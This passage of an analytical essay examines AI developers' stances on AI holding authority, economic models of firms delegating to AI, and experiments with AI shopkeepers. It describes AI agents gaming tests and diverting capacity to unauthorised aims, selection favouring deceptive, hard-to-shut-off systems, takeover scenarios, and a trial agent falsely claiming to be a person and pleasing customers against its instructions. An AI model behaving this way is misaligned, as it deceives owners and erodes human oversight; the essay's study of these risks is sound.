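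Google DeepMind treats the subject mainly as an engineering risk. Its 2025 Frontier Safety Framework added scenarios in which a misaligned model interferes with its operators' ability to direct it, modify it or shut it down. A technical paper on AGI safety that its researchers published the same year concentrates on people who misuse AI and on AI systems that deliberately act against their developers' wishes. It sets aside what it calls structural risks, in which interactions among many people and systems cause harm without any one of them being clearly at fault. That is a reasonable limit for a technical paper, but it excludes the possibility that competition and delegation could lead to AI rule.

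The other large developers have issued shorter statements, mostly about whom their AI will serve:

| Company | Statement | Where it leaves control |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | In July 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, promised "personal superintelligence" for everyone and criticised plans to direct superintelligence centrally | With individual users, on a system that Meta supplies |
| Microsoft | In November 2025 Mustafa Suleyman, its head of AI, called for a "humanist superintelligence" that works within limits and in the service of people | With people, though Suleyman left the means of enforcing it largely open |
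| xAI | The company lists loss of control among the dangers in its 2025 risk framework; Musk argued in 2023 that an AI curious about the universe would want to keep humanity because people are interesting | Partly with the AI, if its curiosity is the main protection |
| Alibaba | In September 2025 Eddie Wu, its chief executive, described a path from AI that learns from people, through AI that assists them, to AI that improves itself and surpasses them | Unsettled, since this is a roadmap for capability and not for authority |

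Musk's argument for xAI is unusual because it relies on an AI finding people interesting, rather than on people being able to overrule it. Wu's roadmap is more typical. Developers in both China and the United States are far more specific about the abilities they want to build than about who will govern systems with those abilities.

### What the executives expect

Executives speak more freely in interviews than in charters, and Musk speaks the most freely. According to Hetzner (2025), in *Elon Musk says even if AI ultimately proves bad for humanity*, he said in July 2025 that the idea that people once managed an economy would one day seem quaint, and that he wanted to be around for the arrival of advanced AI even if it turned out badly. That November he said that AI, not humans, would be in charge in the long run, and that people therefore needed to make sure it was friendly.

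He went further in a July 2026 interview with Zanny Minton Beddoes, the editor-in-chief of *The Economist*. He guessed that AI would exceed the combined intelligence of humanity in about five years, according to the transcript, *Elon Musk on AI* (2026). When Minton Beddoes asked about control in ten years' time, he said people were unlikely to still have it. He argued that the gap in intelligence between AI and people would be much wider than the one between people and chimpanzees, and that it was hard to imagine chimpanzees being in charge. He expected "amazing abundance" for everyone. Minton Beddoes reminded him that he had once put the chance of killer robots wiping out humanity at 10 to 20%, and he agreed that the risk was "not zero".

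These are predictions. NDTV's *Elon Musk Believes Humans Will Lose Control In A Decade* summarised them as a forecast that bots would run the world by 2036. But Musk also said that he could see no way to stop AI, and that perhaps nobody should press a stop button even if one existed, because abundance was the most likely result. Here he went beyond predicting AI rule and accepted it, at least tentatively.

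He hasn't proposed it as a goal. In the same interview he supported an idea from Hassabis for a regulator with both public and private members. He also suggested that the leading AI companies hold regular calls about safety and let competitors examine their new models early. Governments would step in only if a company failed to deal with a problem that others had flagged, Fortune reported. These are light checks for something he expects to outgrow human control, but he would have little reason to suggest any if he wanted to install an AI ruler.

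Altman's best-known remark on the subject is about companies, so its scope is much smaller than Musk's. He told the podcast *Conversations with Tyler* in November 2025 that it would be "shame on me" if OpenAI was not the first big company with an AI chief executive. He was stating a goal as well as a prediction. The Business Times reported that Altman thought people might not accept an AI that could hire and fire at will, and that he could imagine staying on as OpenAI's public face while AI made most of the decisions.

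The two management scholars who wrote the article compare this to the Mechanical Turk, an eighteenth-century chess machine with a human player hidden inside, except that Altman would put the human on the outside and the machine inside. Aghion and Tirole's distinction is more exact, since Altman would keep formal authority over OpenAI while the AI would have most of the real authority. The AI would still fail both conditions for being in charge, because the board could presumably dismiss it and its decisions would cover only one company. The scholars doubt that an AI could lead at all, because they think it can only imitate empathy and ethical judgement, but an AI doesn't need empathy to decide what a company does. Zuckerberg has a similar but more modest aim, and is training an agent to do part of his job at Meta.

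Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, is more doubtful that AI will hold authority in its own right. In a February 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he said that even the most powerful AI would act with authority that a person had delegated to it. He expected the courts to become an obstacle before any runaway AI did, because no society would let people escape blame by saying that the AI was responsible. He also dismissed companies' announcements that they had reached AGI as meaningless self-scoring. His prediction about liability could fail if firms find ways to insure themselves against an AI's mistakes, or if the person who answers for its decisions no longer understands them. Still, his view gives Microsoft a commercial reason to keep a responsible person in the process.

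### Expecting a ruler and building one anyway

A critic might say that these distinctions excuse the companies too easily. If a company builds systems far more capable than people, and its leader expects those systems to end up in charge, it is building a ruler whatever its mission statement promises. Calling the result an unfortunate side effect seems a poor excuse when the leader expected it.

Philosophers have long distinguished what a person intends from what he merely foresees. Suppose a pilot bombs a weapons factory, knowing the blast will kill people who live next door. His mission would still have succeeded if those people had been away that day, whereas a pilot who bombed their homes to spread terror would have failed. The same test works for an AI developer. If its AI delivered all the cures and wealth while people stayed in control, would the developer still lack something it wanted?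 Goertzel would, because his AI Nanny needed authority to protect anybody. Musk apparently would not, since the abundance is what he looks forward to, so by this test he foresees AI rule without intending it.

But foresight can come very close to intention. In English law, a jury may find that a defendant intended a death he didn't want if it was a virtually certain result of his actions and he knew it. Musk has not claimed that much certainty, since "unlikely" leaves some chance that people stay in control. Even so, someone who expects a result, works towards what will cause it and doubts that he would stop it if he could is morally nearly as responsible for it as someone who intends it.

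The objection also shows a weakness in asking whether anybody has arranged a transfer of authority. People gained control over chimpanzees without chimpanzees ever agreeing to it. If Musk's comparison is right, a sufficiently capable AI might take control of people in the same way, without anyone arranging it. The absence of a law or contract putting the AI in charge would then be weak evidence about what its builders had done.

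The companies' usual reply is that advanced AI is coming anyway, so it matters who builds it. Altman gave this reason in 2015, before OpenAI existed. Anthropic gives a version of it in its constitution, calling its position a bet that safety-minded developers should be at the forefront if powerful AI is coming regardless. This is a serious argument for any one company. If Anthropic shut down tomorrow, for example, OpenAI and Google would carry on.

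OpenAI's history shows how each new AI company could truthfully say that the race would go on without it, while also making the race harder to stop. Musk told *The Economist* that he had created OpenAI as a counterweight to Google, that Anthropic then grew out of OpenAI and took the lead, and that all this had sped up AI, which he hadn't wanted. Jacobs reports in *Musk vs. OpenAI trial begins with internal emails, AGI governance* that Musk had stayed out of the field for years for fear of doing harm, and later called his early view naïve. He has now "joined the club", as he put it, with xAI. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who testified as an expert for Musk, told the court that this "winner take all" struggle was itself a threat to humanity.

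A better reply is that greater intelligence doesn't automatically bring control. AI developers design their systems, choose what they learn and keep a switch that can turn them off, whereas chimpanzees had no such control over people. Less intelligent people also routinely hold power over more intelligent ones, as when a board of trustees oversees a brilliant research director. Developers might also keep their systems narrow or make them work under supervision, as Suleyman proposes. Yudkowsky would answer that present training methods cannot reliably give an AI the goals its developers want, so the switch may not work when it is needed. Whether he is right is a technical question, and the companies have not yet shown that he is wrong.

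So the strength of the objection depends on what the builder believes. A company that sincerely expects to keep control is not trying to build a ruler, although it may be reckless, but a company whose leader thinks nobody will keep control can't use that defence. Among the heads of the large developers discussed here, Musk comes closest to knowingly building an AI ruler. However, he does not intend to put one AI above all the others, and his forecast would be equally true of a world with thousands of competing AI systems.

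### How much the statements are worth

There are reasons not to take these executives at their word. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) described the trial as a fight over whether either man could be trusted to put safety ahead of money and control. Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, testified that Altman was not telling the truth when he told her the legal team had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety review, according to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*. Former directors said they had removed him in 2023 partly because of concerns about his honesty and his resistance to their oversight. When Musk's lawyer asked Altman whether he was completely trustworthy, he replied, "I believe so". Musk was also running a for-profit AI company while asking the jury to distrust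 one. Axios reported that the judge told the lawyers she suspected some people would not want to entrust humanity's future to Musk either.

AI companies may exaggerate as well as conceal. An executive who predicts that AI will soon outthink all of humanity is also advertising to investors and recruits, so his forecast is weak evidence of what he privately expects. Emails shown at the trial suggest that executives can sound quite different in private. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told colleagues that he was "highly skeptical" of an imminent breakthrough in AGI, according to Big Technology's *Satya, Sam To Take The Stand This Week*. Microsoft was interested in OpenAI partly because it feared losing OpenAI's business to Amazon.

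The founders' emails deserve more weight than the charters because the founders were arguing with one another rather than addressing the public. But OpenAI chose which emails to publish in 2024, and in its summary it accuses Musk of demanding "absolute control", although he wrote in his own email that his control would fade quickly. The emails also cover only one company's early years, and no comparable lawsuit has made public the files of Anthropic, Google DeepMind or Alibaba.

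Another limit of documents about how a model should behave is that they record only what a company is aiming for. Anthropic can write that Claude must never help anybody seize power, but only tests and experience can show whether Claude would refuse. The company can also rewrite the document. A company's actions when a promise becomes hard to keep are more informative, so the pauses that several developers announced in 2026 matter more than another statement of principle.

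OpenAI's history is a reason for caution even about sincere promises. In December 2015 its founders announced a laboratory with no obligation to make money for investors. In January 2018 Brockman still thought that it should try its best to remain a non-profit, because its duty was to humanity, and that it should not risk destroying the world in a close race. By then he and his colleagues had also concluded that they could not keep up with Google without billions of dollars. They set up a for-profit arm in 2019, and OpenAI completed its conversion in October 2025. This could have happened even if nobody lied in 2015, because the founders wanted to stay in the race and donors would not give enough to pay for it.

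## Why competing firms might delegate, and what holds them back

OpenAI's founders took investors' money because they expected to fall behind Google without it. A firm that has never built an AI system can face similar pressure to use one, even if nobody wants an AI to be in charge. If software sets prices or places orders faster and more cheaply than managers do, the firm's rivals can adopt it and charge less. A firm that still has a person make each decision then loses customers until it adopts the software too or closes.

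The argument depends on three conditions. The AI has to do the work well enough, customers have to care about the time or money it saves, and the losses from its mistakes have to fall largely on somebody other than the firm that uses it. Much of this section is about the third condition.

### The production web

AI researcher Andrew Critch's 2021 post *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* gives the best-known version of the argument. It tells several stories in which humanity dies out because of AI, although no single person or machine is the cause. In one, the "production web", companies automate until they can trade with one another without people.

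*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) retells the story from inside a firm. The company improves one department at a time, never planning to automate everything, and software gradually takes over tasks such as production scheduling. Managers try to supervise, but the system places hundreds of orders while they are still reviewing the first batch. A chief executive who insists on human approval for major decisions needs hours to close a deal that her competitors close in minutes.

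Critch and Stuart Russell restated the scenario in *TASRA* (2023), which attributes the handover to two competitive pressures. Firms automate internally to work faster, and they prefer to deal with other automated firms because those deals also go faster. The second pressure grows as more firms automate. An automated firm gains little from negotiating at machine speed if its suppliers take a day to reply, but once most suppliers are automated, the slower ones may lose deals before they hear about them.

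In the story, the companies supply cheap goods to everyone for a while, and their boards cannot tell whether the companies are serving humanity or merely appeasing it. Eventually the companies can get everything they need from one another, so they have no commercial reason to protect people, who by then can no longer stop them.

The story moves rather quickly from firms that run without people to firms that no longer serve people. A fully automated haulage company could still pay dividends, and its shareholders could spend them on food. Competition forces the company to carry freight efficiently but doesn't force its owners to reinvest all the profit. A company whose owners took out a little each year would grow more slowly than one whose owners took nothing, but the difference could be small for a very long time.

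The owners' control would also have to fail, and the need for speed might cause that. Suppose the AI that runs the haulage company consults the board every week, and the directors find that waiting for these meetings loses them contracts. They tell the AI to act without their approval. They can still veto its decisions but don't have time to, so it settles many questions differently from how they would have. Every board in the industry might prefer that all of them kept their meetings, but no board wants to be the only one, and competition law makes it risky for rivals to agree on such things.

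Speed matters more in some businesses than in others, though. Minutes matter a great deal in share trading, but a shipyard bidding for a two-year contract to build a ferry loses very little if its directors take a night to consider the offer. The production web is therefore most plausible where firms make many small, quick deals, and least plausible where a few large decisions account for most of the money.

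### Which AI systems spread

Critch's story is mainly about firms. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) argues that competition would lead those firms to use AI systems that deceive people, gain power and are hard to switch off, even if most developers tried to build better ones.

He relies on three conditions that the biologist Richard Lewontin set out for natural selection. Individuals must vary, later ones must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must spread faster than others. None of this requires genes. Companies will customise AI agents for different jobs, developers will build new agents by copying or adapting old ones, and customers will buy more of some than of others.

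The speed of selection follows from simple arithmetic. Let p be the share of AI agents that work without human review. In each round of purchases, their number is multiplied by w₁, while the number of reviewed agents is multiplied by w₂. The new share is

p·w₁ / (p·w₁ + (1 − p)·w₂).

Suppose that a tenth of agents start without review, and that their number grows by 20% with each round of replacement while the number of other agents grows by 10%. Their share rises to only 10.8% after one round and takes about 25 rounds to reach half. A government would have about 25 years to notice if firms replaced their agents once a year, but only about two if they replaced them every month. Hendrycks expects AI systems to go through generations far faster than animals do, especially once they help to design their successors.

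He also describes how human review might disappear. At first, people carefully check what an AI produces. When they have found nothing to correct for months or years, the company drops the checks to save money. It then gives the AI vaguer instructions, such as to run a new marketing campaign based on past successes, and may let the AI use bank accounts or hire and fire staff to carry them out.

Some of the traits he expects to spread, such as accuracy, are welcome. But an AI that only appears useful may sell as well as one that is useful. If one system is easy to turn off and another is built into a company's daily operations, the second is more likely to be running in ten years, even if neither wants to survive. Firms may also weaken the limits they set, because an agent told not to get caught breaking the law has more options than one told never to break it.

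The argument's weak point is that Lewontin's conditions show only that some traits will spread, not which ones. Hendrycks uses web browsers as an example of evolution outside biology. Chrome spread because it worked better than Internet Explorer, and it did so without taking control of the world from people. Dogs also evolved under selection, and they became tame because people chose which ones to breed. Firms will choose their AI systems in much the same way. If an owner finds out that his bookkeeping agent lies to him, he will replace it.

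So the argument works best for traits that buyers can't see or don't mind. An agent that is good at lying might deceive its owner without being caught. Owners don't mind if an agent discreetly breaks the law, because they profit from it and somebody else suffers.

Hendrycks argues that competition already erodes safety. As evidence, he compares IBM's chess program Deep Blue, which followed rules its programmers could inspect, with later systems that learned for themselves and that nobody fully understands. Developers did accept less transparency in return for better performance, but that doesn't show they would accept a system that disobeys them.

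He thinks many different agents are more likely than a single dominant AI, because customers have different needs and varied groups make better decisions. He accepts that unprecedented global coordination could stop the competition, and he proposes limits on what AI agents may do and institutions that encourage cooperation. If he is right and such measures fail, people would lose control to many AI systems rather than to one ruler.

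### Two delivery companies

An invented example shows how competition can lead two firms to a result that neither wants. North and South are the only delivery companies in a city. Each can keep its human managers or delegate their decisions to an AI. The table shows each company's yearly profit in millions, with North's first.

| | South keeps its managers | South delegates |
|---|---|---|
| North keeps its managers | 10, 10 | 5, 13 |
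| North delegates | 13, 5 | 8, 8 |

If South keeps its managers, North earns 13 by delegating and 10 by keeping its own. If South delegates, North earns 8 by delegating and 5 otherwise. So North does better to delegate whatever South does, and South can reason the same way. The result is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both delegate and earn 8 each, although they would have earned 10 each by keeping their managers. They earn less because they now share a risk, such as a fault in their AI systems that could stop every van in the city on the same morning.

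Now suppose that the city charges each company that delegates a fee of 4 million a year for the harm it causes. A company that delegates alone then earns 9 million instead of 13 million, and two companies that both delegate earn 4 million each instead of 8 million. North now does better to keep its managers whatever South does. If South keeps its own, North earns 10 million by keeping its managers and 9 million by delegating. If South delegates, North earns 5 million by keeping them and 4 million by delegating. The fee changes only who bears the loss, since the AI is as fast and cheap as before.

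In this example, delegating always adds 3 to a company's own profit and takes 5 from its rival's. Any charge above 3 is therefore enough to stop a company from delegating. With a charge of 2, both companies would still delegate and would only be poorer. The city doesn't have to measure the harm exactly, but its estimate can't be too far below the actual harm.

A court might well charge North too little, because it would not count all of that 5 as harm. Perhaps 3 of it comes from customers who preferred the cheaper company, and companies don't normally owe damages for winning customers. The other 2 would come from the added risk of a citywide breakdown. If a court made North pay only for that risk, North would still delegate.

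The table also omits customers. Two petrol stations that keep cutting their prices until both earn less are in the same position as North and South, but drivers benefit. Lower profits therefore don't prove that anything has gone wrong. The case for a charge depends on the breakdown and on how many people with no stake in either company it would hurt.

North and South might also restrain themselves, since they compete year after year. Suppose each keeps its managers until the other delegates, then delegates permanently. A company that delegates first gets 13 that year and 8 every year afterwards, compared with 10 every year if it keeps its managers. Keeping them is the better choice if the company values each year's profit at 60% or more of the previous year's. But each company has to be able to see whether the other has delegated. That is difficult if South's managers still sign papers they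 no longer read, and it would be harder still with fifty companies in the city.

### People who stop looking

A firm may also keep people in charge of a decision for reasons unrelated to harm to outsiders. Susan Athey, Kevin Bryan and Joshua Gans considered one in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2020). An employee often has to work to find out which choice is best. If the AI is going to decide anyway, he has less reason to do so, and the firm loses whatever he would have discovered.

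Suppose a bank lends to small shops. A loan decision is worth 90 to the bank on average if its loan officer has visited the shop, and 75 if an AI decides from the accounts. The bank lets the officer decide when he has visited and leaves the rest to the AI. Because the officer knows that the AI will do a decent job without him, he visits only 30% of the shops, and the average decision is worth 0.3 × 90 + 0.7 × 75, or 79.5. The bank could do better with a cruder AI whose decisions were worth only 60, because the officer might then feel obliged to visit 80% of the shops, which would raise the average to 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 60, or 84.

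These numbers are made up, but Athey, Bryan and Gans reach the same kind of conclusion in their model. A firm that needs its employee's effort is more likely to leave the decision with him, and it may choose to invest less in making its AI reliable. Aghion and Tirole's point about effort still applies to the people who work alongside software, though not to the software itself.

This restraint lasts only while people can learn something useful that the AI can't. In the example, once the AI's decisions are worth 85 on their own, the bank has no reason to encourage visits. Reversing course later would also be hard, because a loan officer who hasn't visited a shop in five years may no longer know what to look for.

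### The cost of checking

Firms could let an AI decide and pay somebody to check the result. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that this checking will become the main constraint on the use of AI. They say that computing power and accumulated knowledge keep making tasks cheaper to automate, while the cost of verifying the work falls much more slowly because it depends on human experts' time and experience. The gap between what AI agents can do and what people can afford to check therefore widens.

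They use this to explain why chatbots, image generators and short pieces of code caught on first. A person can tell within seconds whether a picture is what she asked for, but it takes much longer to find out whether an agent has run a supply chain sensibly for six months. Work that is cheap to automate and to check falls into what they call the "safe industrial zone". If it is cheap to automate but too expensive to check, it falls into the "runaway risk zone".

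Catalini and colleagues think that competition will push firms into that second zone, and that they will deploy AI systems without checking them. Whether firms do this probably depends on who bears the losses from the mistakes, as another invented example suggests.

An insurer pays a clerk £40 to settle each claim, and the clerk makes no errors. An AI costs £1 per claim but gets one in fifty wrong. Each error costs £2,000, so errors add an average of £40 per claim. A person who checks the AI's decisions catches every error. The table shows the insurer's cost per claim.

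| | Clerk decides | AI decides and a person checks | AI decides unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|
| A check costs £30 and the insurer pays for every error | £40 | £31 | £41 |
| A check costs £45 and the insurer pays for every error | £40 | £46 | £41 |
| A check costs £45 and the insurer pays a quarter of each error's cost | £40 | £46 | £11 |

When the insurer pays for the AI's errors, it uses the AI and checks the results if checking is cheap, and goes back to the clerk if checking is expensive. It leaves the AI unchecked only when its customers bear most of the cost of the errors. So expensive checking can either discourage delegation or make it more reckless, depending on who is liable. Catalini and colleagues therefore want liability rules that make firms carry the risk, and they expect a market for insuring AI agents' actions to develop. Similarly, Nadella predicts that the law will require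 a person to be responsible.

They are more worried about where the checkers will come from. Junior staff learn to judge work by doing a lot of it, and firms that automate the routine work stop training them. Senior experts may write down what they know to help train the AI that replaces them. Both would make checking more expensive just when firms needed more of it. They could also cause a manager to permanently lose real authority in Aghion and Tirole's sense.

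AI systems could check one another, but Catalini and colleagues warn that this produces false confidence when the systems share the same blind spots. The risk depends on the task. A simple program can check a formal mathematical proof line by line without sharing the weaknesses of the AI that wrote it, but no such program exists for deciding whether an employee's dismissal was fair. The paper is a theory with some confident forecasts, so it can't show how much of the economy's work can be checked more like a proof than like a dismissal.

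### An agent with a second aim

The examples so far treat an AI's mistakes as accidents. Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, asks what happens if the AI also pursues something its owner never wanted. Pinter works at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, though the views in the paper are his own. In his model, firms have already handed over their computing capacity and can't produce anything without AI, so the model doesn't explain why they adopted it.

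The economy consists of a large number of small, identical firms. Each has an AI agent that divides the firm's capacity between useful work and an unauthorised task. A software agent, for instance, might put effort into passing performance tests without delivering the software that the tests were meant to measure. The owner knows what the agent is after but can't control how it uses the capacity. The agent chooses the amount to divert, b, that maximises

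m(X)·Π(A − b) + f(b).

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| A | The AI capacity that the firm has installed |
| b | The part of that capacity that the agent diverts |
| Π(A − b) | The firm's profit when A − b is left for useful work |
| X | Total diversion by all the agents in the economy |
| m(X) | The share of its profit that a firm can expect to keep, given the risk of a loss that hits every firm |
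| f(b) | The agent's score on the unauthorised task, which rises with b but ever more slowly |

The agent therefore gives some weight to both its owner's profit and its own score. It diverts capacity until the score gained from one more unit equals the expected profit the firm would lose.

Market prices make diversion less attractive as it spreads. If agents everywhere divert more AI, less is left for useful work, and firms want fewer workers to use alongside it. The number of workers is fixed, so wages fall until everybody has a job again. Lower wages make the remaining useful AI more profitable, so each agent gives up more profit by diverting another unit of AI.

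The size of this effect follows from one of Pinter's numerical examples, in which labour's share of output is 40% and output rises with the 0.2 power of useful capacity. If agents divert half of all capacity, output falls by only 13%, but the profit from one more useful unit rises by 74%. It would have risen by 59% even at the old wage, because useful AI had become scarce, and the fall in wages accounts for the rest.

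All this works only because the agent cares about profit. If its objective contained only the score f(b), it would divert everything and no change in wages would stop it. Pinter suggests that an agent might care about profit because the firm's revenue pays for its computing budget. That seems plausible for some agents, but it is an assumption about how developers will have trained them.

### How shared risk can make things worse

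Diversion also has a cost for other firms. Pinter assumes that the more capacity agents divert in total, the likelier it is that some common event destroys part of everyone's output. He mentions the incident of July 2026 in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as a reminder that an agent can do harm outside the firm that runs it. If q is the probability of the event and ρ is the fraction of output that survives it, then

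m(X) = 1 − q + ρq, with q = 1 − e^(−ξX),

where ξ measures how strongly the risk responds to diversion.

The common loss reduces profits but not the agent's score, because the agent can get credit for passing a test today even if a disaster wipes out the firm's income tomorrow. As diversion rises, m(X) falls and useful work becomes less rewarding, so agents divert even more. This feedback works against the discipline that prices provide.

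When the feedback is strong enough, the same economy can settle in two very different states. In Pinter's illustration, the common event destroys 99% of output and ξ is 5. If every agent expects the others to divert about 3% of their capacity, firms can expect to keep about 86% of their profits, so useful work is worth doing and each agent diverts about 3%. If every agent expects the others to divert 87%, firms can expect to keep only about 2%, so agents have hardly any reason to work for the owner and each diverts 87%. A bank run has a similar logic, since leaving your money in the bank makes sense only if you expect other people to do the same.

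A third equilibrium, at about 35%, is unstable. If agents expect slightly more diversion than that, their responses lead towards 87%, and if they expect slightly less, towards 3%. Pinter points out that this describes how expectations would adjust, and that he hasn't modelled how a real economy would move between these states.

The example also shows that an agent with a bad objective may behave well. If it puts little enough weight on its score, it diverts nothing, because even the first unit costs too much profit. But over part of that range there is also a bad equilibrium, in which the same agents divert most of their capacity because they expect other agents to do so. A firm that tested its agent while other agents were diverting nothing would therefore learn little about how it would behave if they were diverting most of their capacity.

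### When more AI helps

Owners in this model tend to install too much AI. Each owner ignores that when all firms expand, wages rise and the common risk grows, and that both changes encourage agents to divert more. In one of Pinter's examples, the last unit of capacity costs 0.200, measured in owners' welfare, but benefits society by only 0.141. Everybody would be better off if all firms cut their capacity by about 14%. The delivery companies had the same problem, and the obvious remedy is a charge.

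With two industries, the conclusion can reverse. Suppose one industry makes software, another makes devices, and customers need both. If device makers install more AI, they produce more devices and software becomes relatively scarce. Its price rises, so the software agents have more to gain from useful work and divert less. In Pinter's numerical example, agents in the first industry (software here) divert 61% of their capacity and those in the second (devices) divert 0.25%. Adding capacity in the second industry reduces total diversion and makes people better off, but the market provides too little of that capacity.

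In the example, a charge on AI in the first industry then raises welfare, while a charge on AI in the second lowers it. Charging both equally still raises welfare, and did so in all 27 variations that Pinter tried. The harm from charging only the second industry is a less robust result, because it depends on customers being unable to switch easily from software to devices. The example shows that AI in one industry can restrain AI in another, but a government would need far better measurements than anyone has to set a different charge for each industry.

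Pinter also considers firms that pay to verify what their agents do, for example with hidden tests that are harder to cheat. At a given capacity, verification reduces diversion, but it doesn't always make people better off. If all firms verify more, useful production expands and wages rise, which gives the agents more reason to divert again and wastes some of the money. Shifting a little spending from extra capacity to verification works better, because it lowers the common risk without reducing useful output.

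### Numbers from language models

Pinter had no data on how much capacity real agents divert, so he asked language models to assess an imaginary economy of 10,000 software firms over one year. He asked how much the agents would divert if there were no common risk, how likely a common loss would be if they diverted 10%, and how much income would remain after that loss. He collected twelve assessments, three each from versions of Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok.

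The results are reassuring, but they are weak evidence. With the language models' central answers, agents divert between 1% and 7% of capacity, the chance of a common loss is between 0.1% and 1.3%, and there is only one equilibrium. The low diversion comes from the answers themselves, as Pinter acknowledges. One Claude assessment put diversion without common risk at 2%, and the equations turned this into 2.011%. The twelve answers aren't independent, since language models learn from much the same text. The answers also use different definitions of diversion, and some include only cheating on tests within a firm.

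The less central answers are much less comforting. Two of the language models' 36 scenarios imply probabilities of about 68% and 83% for a common loss. Pinter also produced three equilibria by combining values within one response's ranges. Nobody knows how likely any of these cases is. Pinter calls the exercise exploratory and suggests estimating the model from data on what agents actually do.

### One controller for many firms

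So far, each agent has been too small to affect wages or the common risk. Pinter also considers a common controller, such as an outside provider that directs the AI capacity of many firms and tries to maximize the sum of their profits and scores. This is closer to a single AI in charge than anything else in the model.

Two things change when the controller is large. It takes into account that useful AI raises the wages its clients have to pay, so diversion costs them less than it would cost a single firm. It also takes into account that diversion endangers all of its clients, which a small agent would ignore. The first effect makes the controller divert more and the second makes it divert less. If the controller serves a fraction α of all firms, it values a unit of useful capacity at the amount an independent agent would, multiplied by

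1 − ℓα + α(1 − ℓ)·e·a/γ.

Here ℓ is labour's share of output, a is the useful capacity that remains, γ measures how much output depends on that capacity, and e is the rate at which extra diversion reduces the profits firms expect to keep.

Which effect is larger depends on how dangerous diversion is. In the example with two stable states, where a common loss destroys almost everything, the second effect is so much larger that a controller serving every firm would divert nothing. But the language models' central answers describe a mild risk, and labour's share is 60% in that part of the paper, so the effect on wages is larger in all twelve cases. With the Claude assessment that gave 2% for independent agents, the formula implies that four equally large controllers would each divert about 10% of their clients' capacity, and a single controller about 45%.

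Those percentages are no more reliable than the guesses behind them, and they depend on the assumption that the supply of workers is fixed. Still, they make the reassuring central case look fragile. Diversion that is low among thousands of independent agents may not stay low once a few providers direct them all.

When a vendor sells the same model to a thousand firms, each firm gives its own copy separate instructions, so the vendor is not yet a controller of this kind. But the firms' decisions may still lean the same way, because they all inherit the limits set by the vendor's training. Park calls this "stacked delegation". He also calculates how far a model must move from its usual behaviour to reverse a recommendation. The distance is about three times as great for a model that normally favours one option 99% of the time as for one that favours it 90% of the time.

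Customers' freedom to leave would most limit such a vendor's power. Pinter fixes in advance which firms each controller serves, so those firms cannot switch to a provider whose agents divert less. He suggests that later work add that choice and examine whether agents from different providers might collude to weaken it.

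## Experiments with AI managers

Pinter had to ask language models how AI agents would behave because nobody had good records from real firms. Andon Labs, a start-up in San Francisco, has been collecting such records since 2025. Its founders, Lukas Petersson and Axel Backlund, give an AI agent a vending machine, a shop or a café, and money to spend, and watch what it does. The table lists four of their trials and a plan by another start-up, Skyfall AI, to buy a company for an AI to run.

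| Trial | Model | Money at the start | What the AI could decide | Financial result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shop in Anthropic's office, spring 2025 | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | About $1,000 | Stock, prices, replies to customers | Under $800 left after about a month |
| Kiosk in *The Wall Street Journal*'s newsroom, late 2025 | Claude | $1,000 | Stock and prices, with orders of up to $80 | More than $1,000 in debt |
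| Andon Market, San Francisco, from April 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 at first | $100,000 | Stock, prices, opening hours, rotas, hiring | About $60,000 left after five months |
| Andon Café, Stockholm, from April 2026 | Google's Gemini | More than $21,000 | Menu, suppliers, stock, hiring | Under $5,000 left by early May |
| Skyfall AI's purchase, announced in July 2026 | Skyfall's own system | Up to $1 million, to buy the company | Pricing, marketing, customer support, finance, operations | Only a plan when announced |

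### Project Vend

Anthropic and Andon Labs called their first trial Project Vend. As Anthropic describes it, the shop was a small refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for payment. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the products, set the prices, decided when to restock and answered customers on Slack, a workplace messaging service. Andon Labs' staff carried the goods and, without telling Claudius, played the wholesaler. Claudius's email tool could not reach anyone outside the experiment.

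Claudius quickly found suppliers for unusual products, such as a Dutch brand of chocolate milk, and refused requests for harmful substances, but it otherwise ran the shop badly. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish drink that cost $15 online, Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind. It sold metal cubes at a loss and charged $3 for cans of Coke Zero next to a staff fridge where the same drink was free. One employee asked why Anthropic staff got a 25% discount when they were nearly all of its customers. Claudius agreed and announced that it would abolish discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

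For a day or so it also claimed to be a person. On the night of 31 March it said it had visited the Simpsons' fictional address to sign a contract, and the next morning it promised to deliver orders wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Anthropic never worked out what caused this.

Anthropic suspects that training Claude as a helpful assistant made it too willing to grant requests. This resembles the second aim in Pinter's model. Claudius had instructions to run a profitable shop but often pleased whoever was typing instead.

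Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes the same behavior in a larger group of machines. By then the company had installed seven, mostly in the offices of AI firms, and had tried six models. The machines had taken in more than $14,000 from over 500 users, but no agent had made a meaningful profit, even though staff regularly stepped in. One customer persuaded an agent to put scores for "trust" and "business" in every message. The agent then sold another customer $50,000 of store credit for $1,000, and let him pay the $1,000 out of the credit. In Pinter's terms, the agent was raising a score, in this case one a customer had invented, at the expense of the firm's profit.

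The same promotion offered a Tesla Cybertruck for $1. After someone asked whether the promotion was affordable, the agent estimated that it would cost about $493,000 and bring in $40. The agent asked Andon Labs what to do, then cancelled the orders. In another case, a person reviewing outgoing messages stopped an email in which an agent offered to license algorithms from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for a vending business. The agents had a lot of freedom, but people caught some of their worst decisions before those decisions affected outsiders.

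Andon Labs found less to worry about when it looked for attempts to gain power. No agent refused maintenance or a shutdown. In one deployment, an agent acted as chief executive over two others for months, and neither tried to get around its decisions. One agent did create a board of directors and appoint a trusted customer as chairman. However, an agent that sells snacks has little use for more power, so these results are weak evidence of how agents would behave with more at stake.

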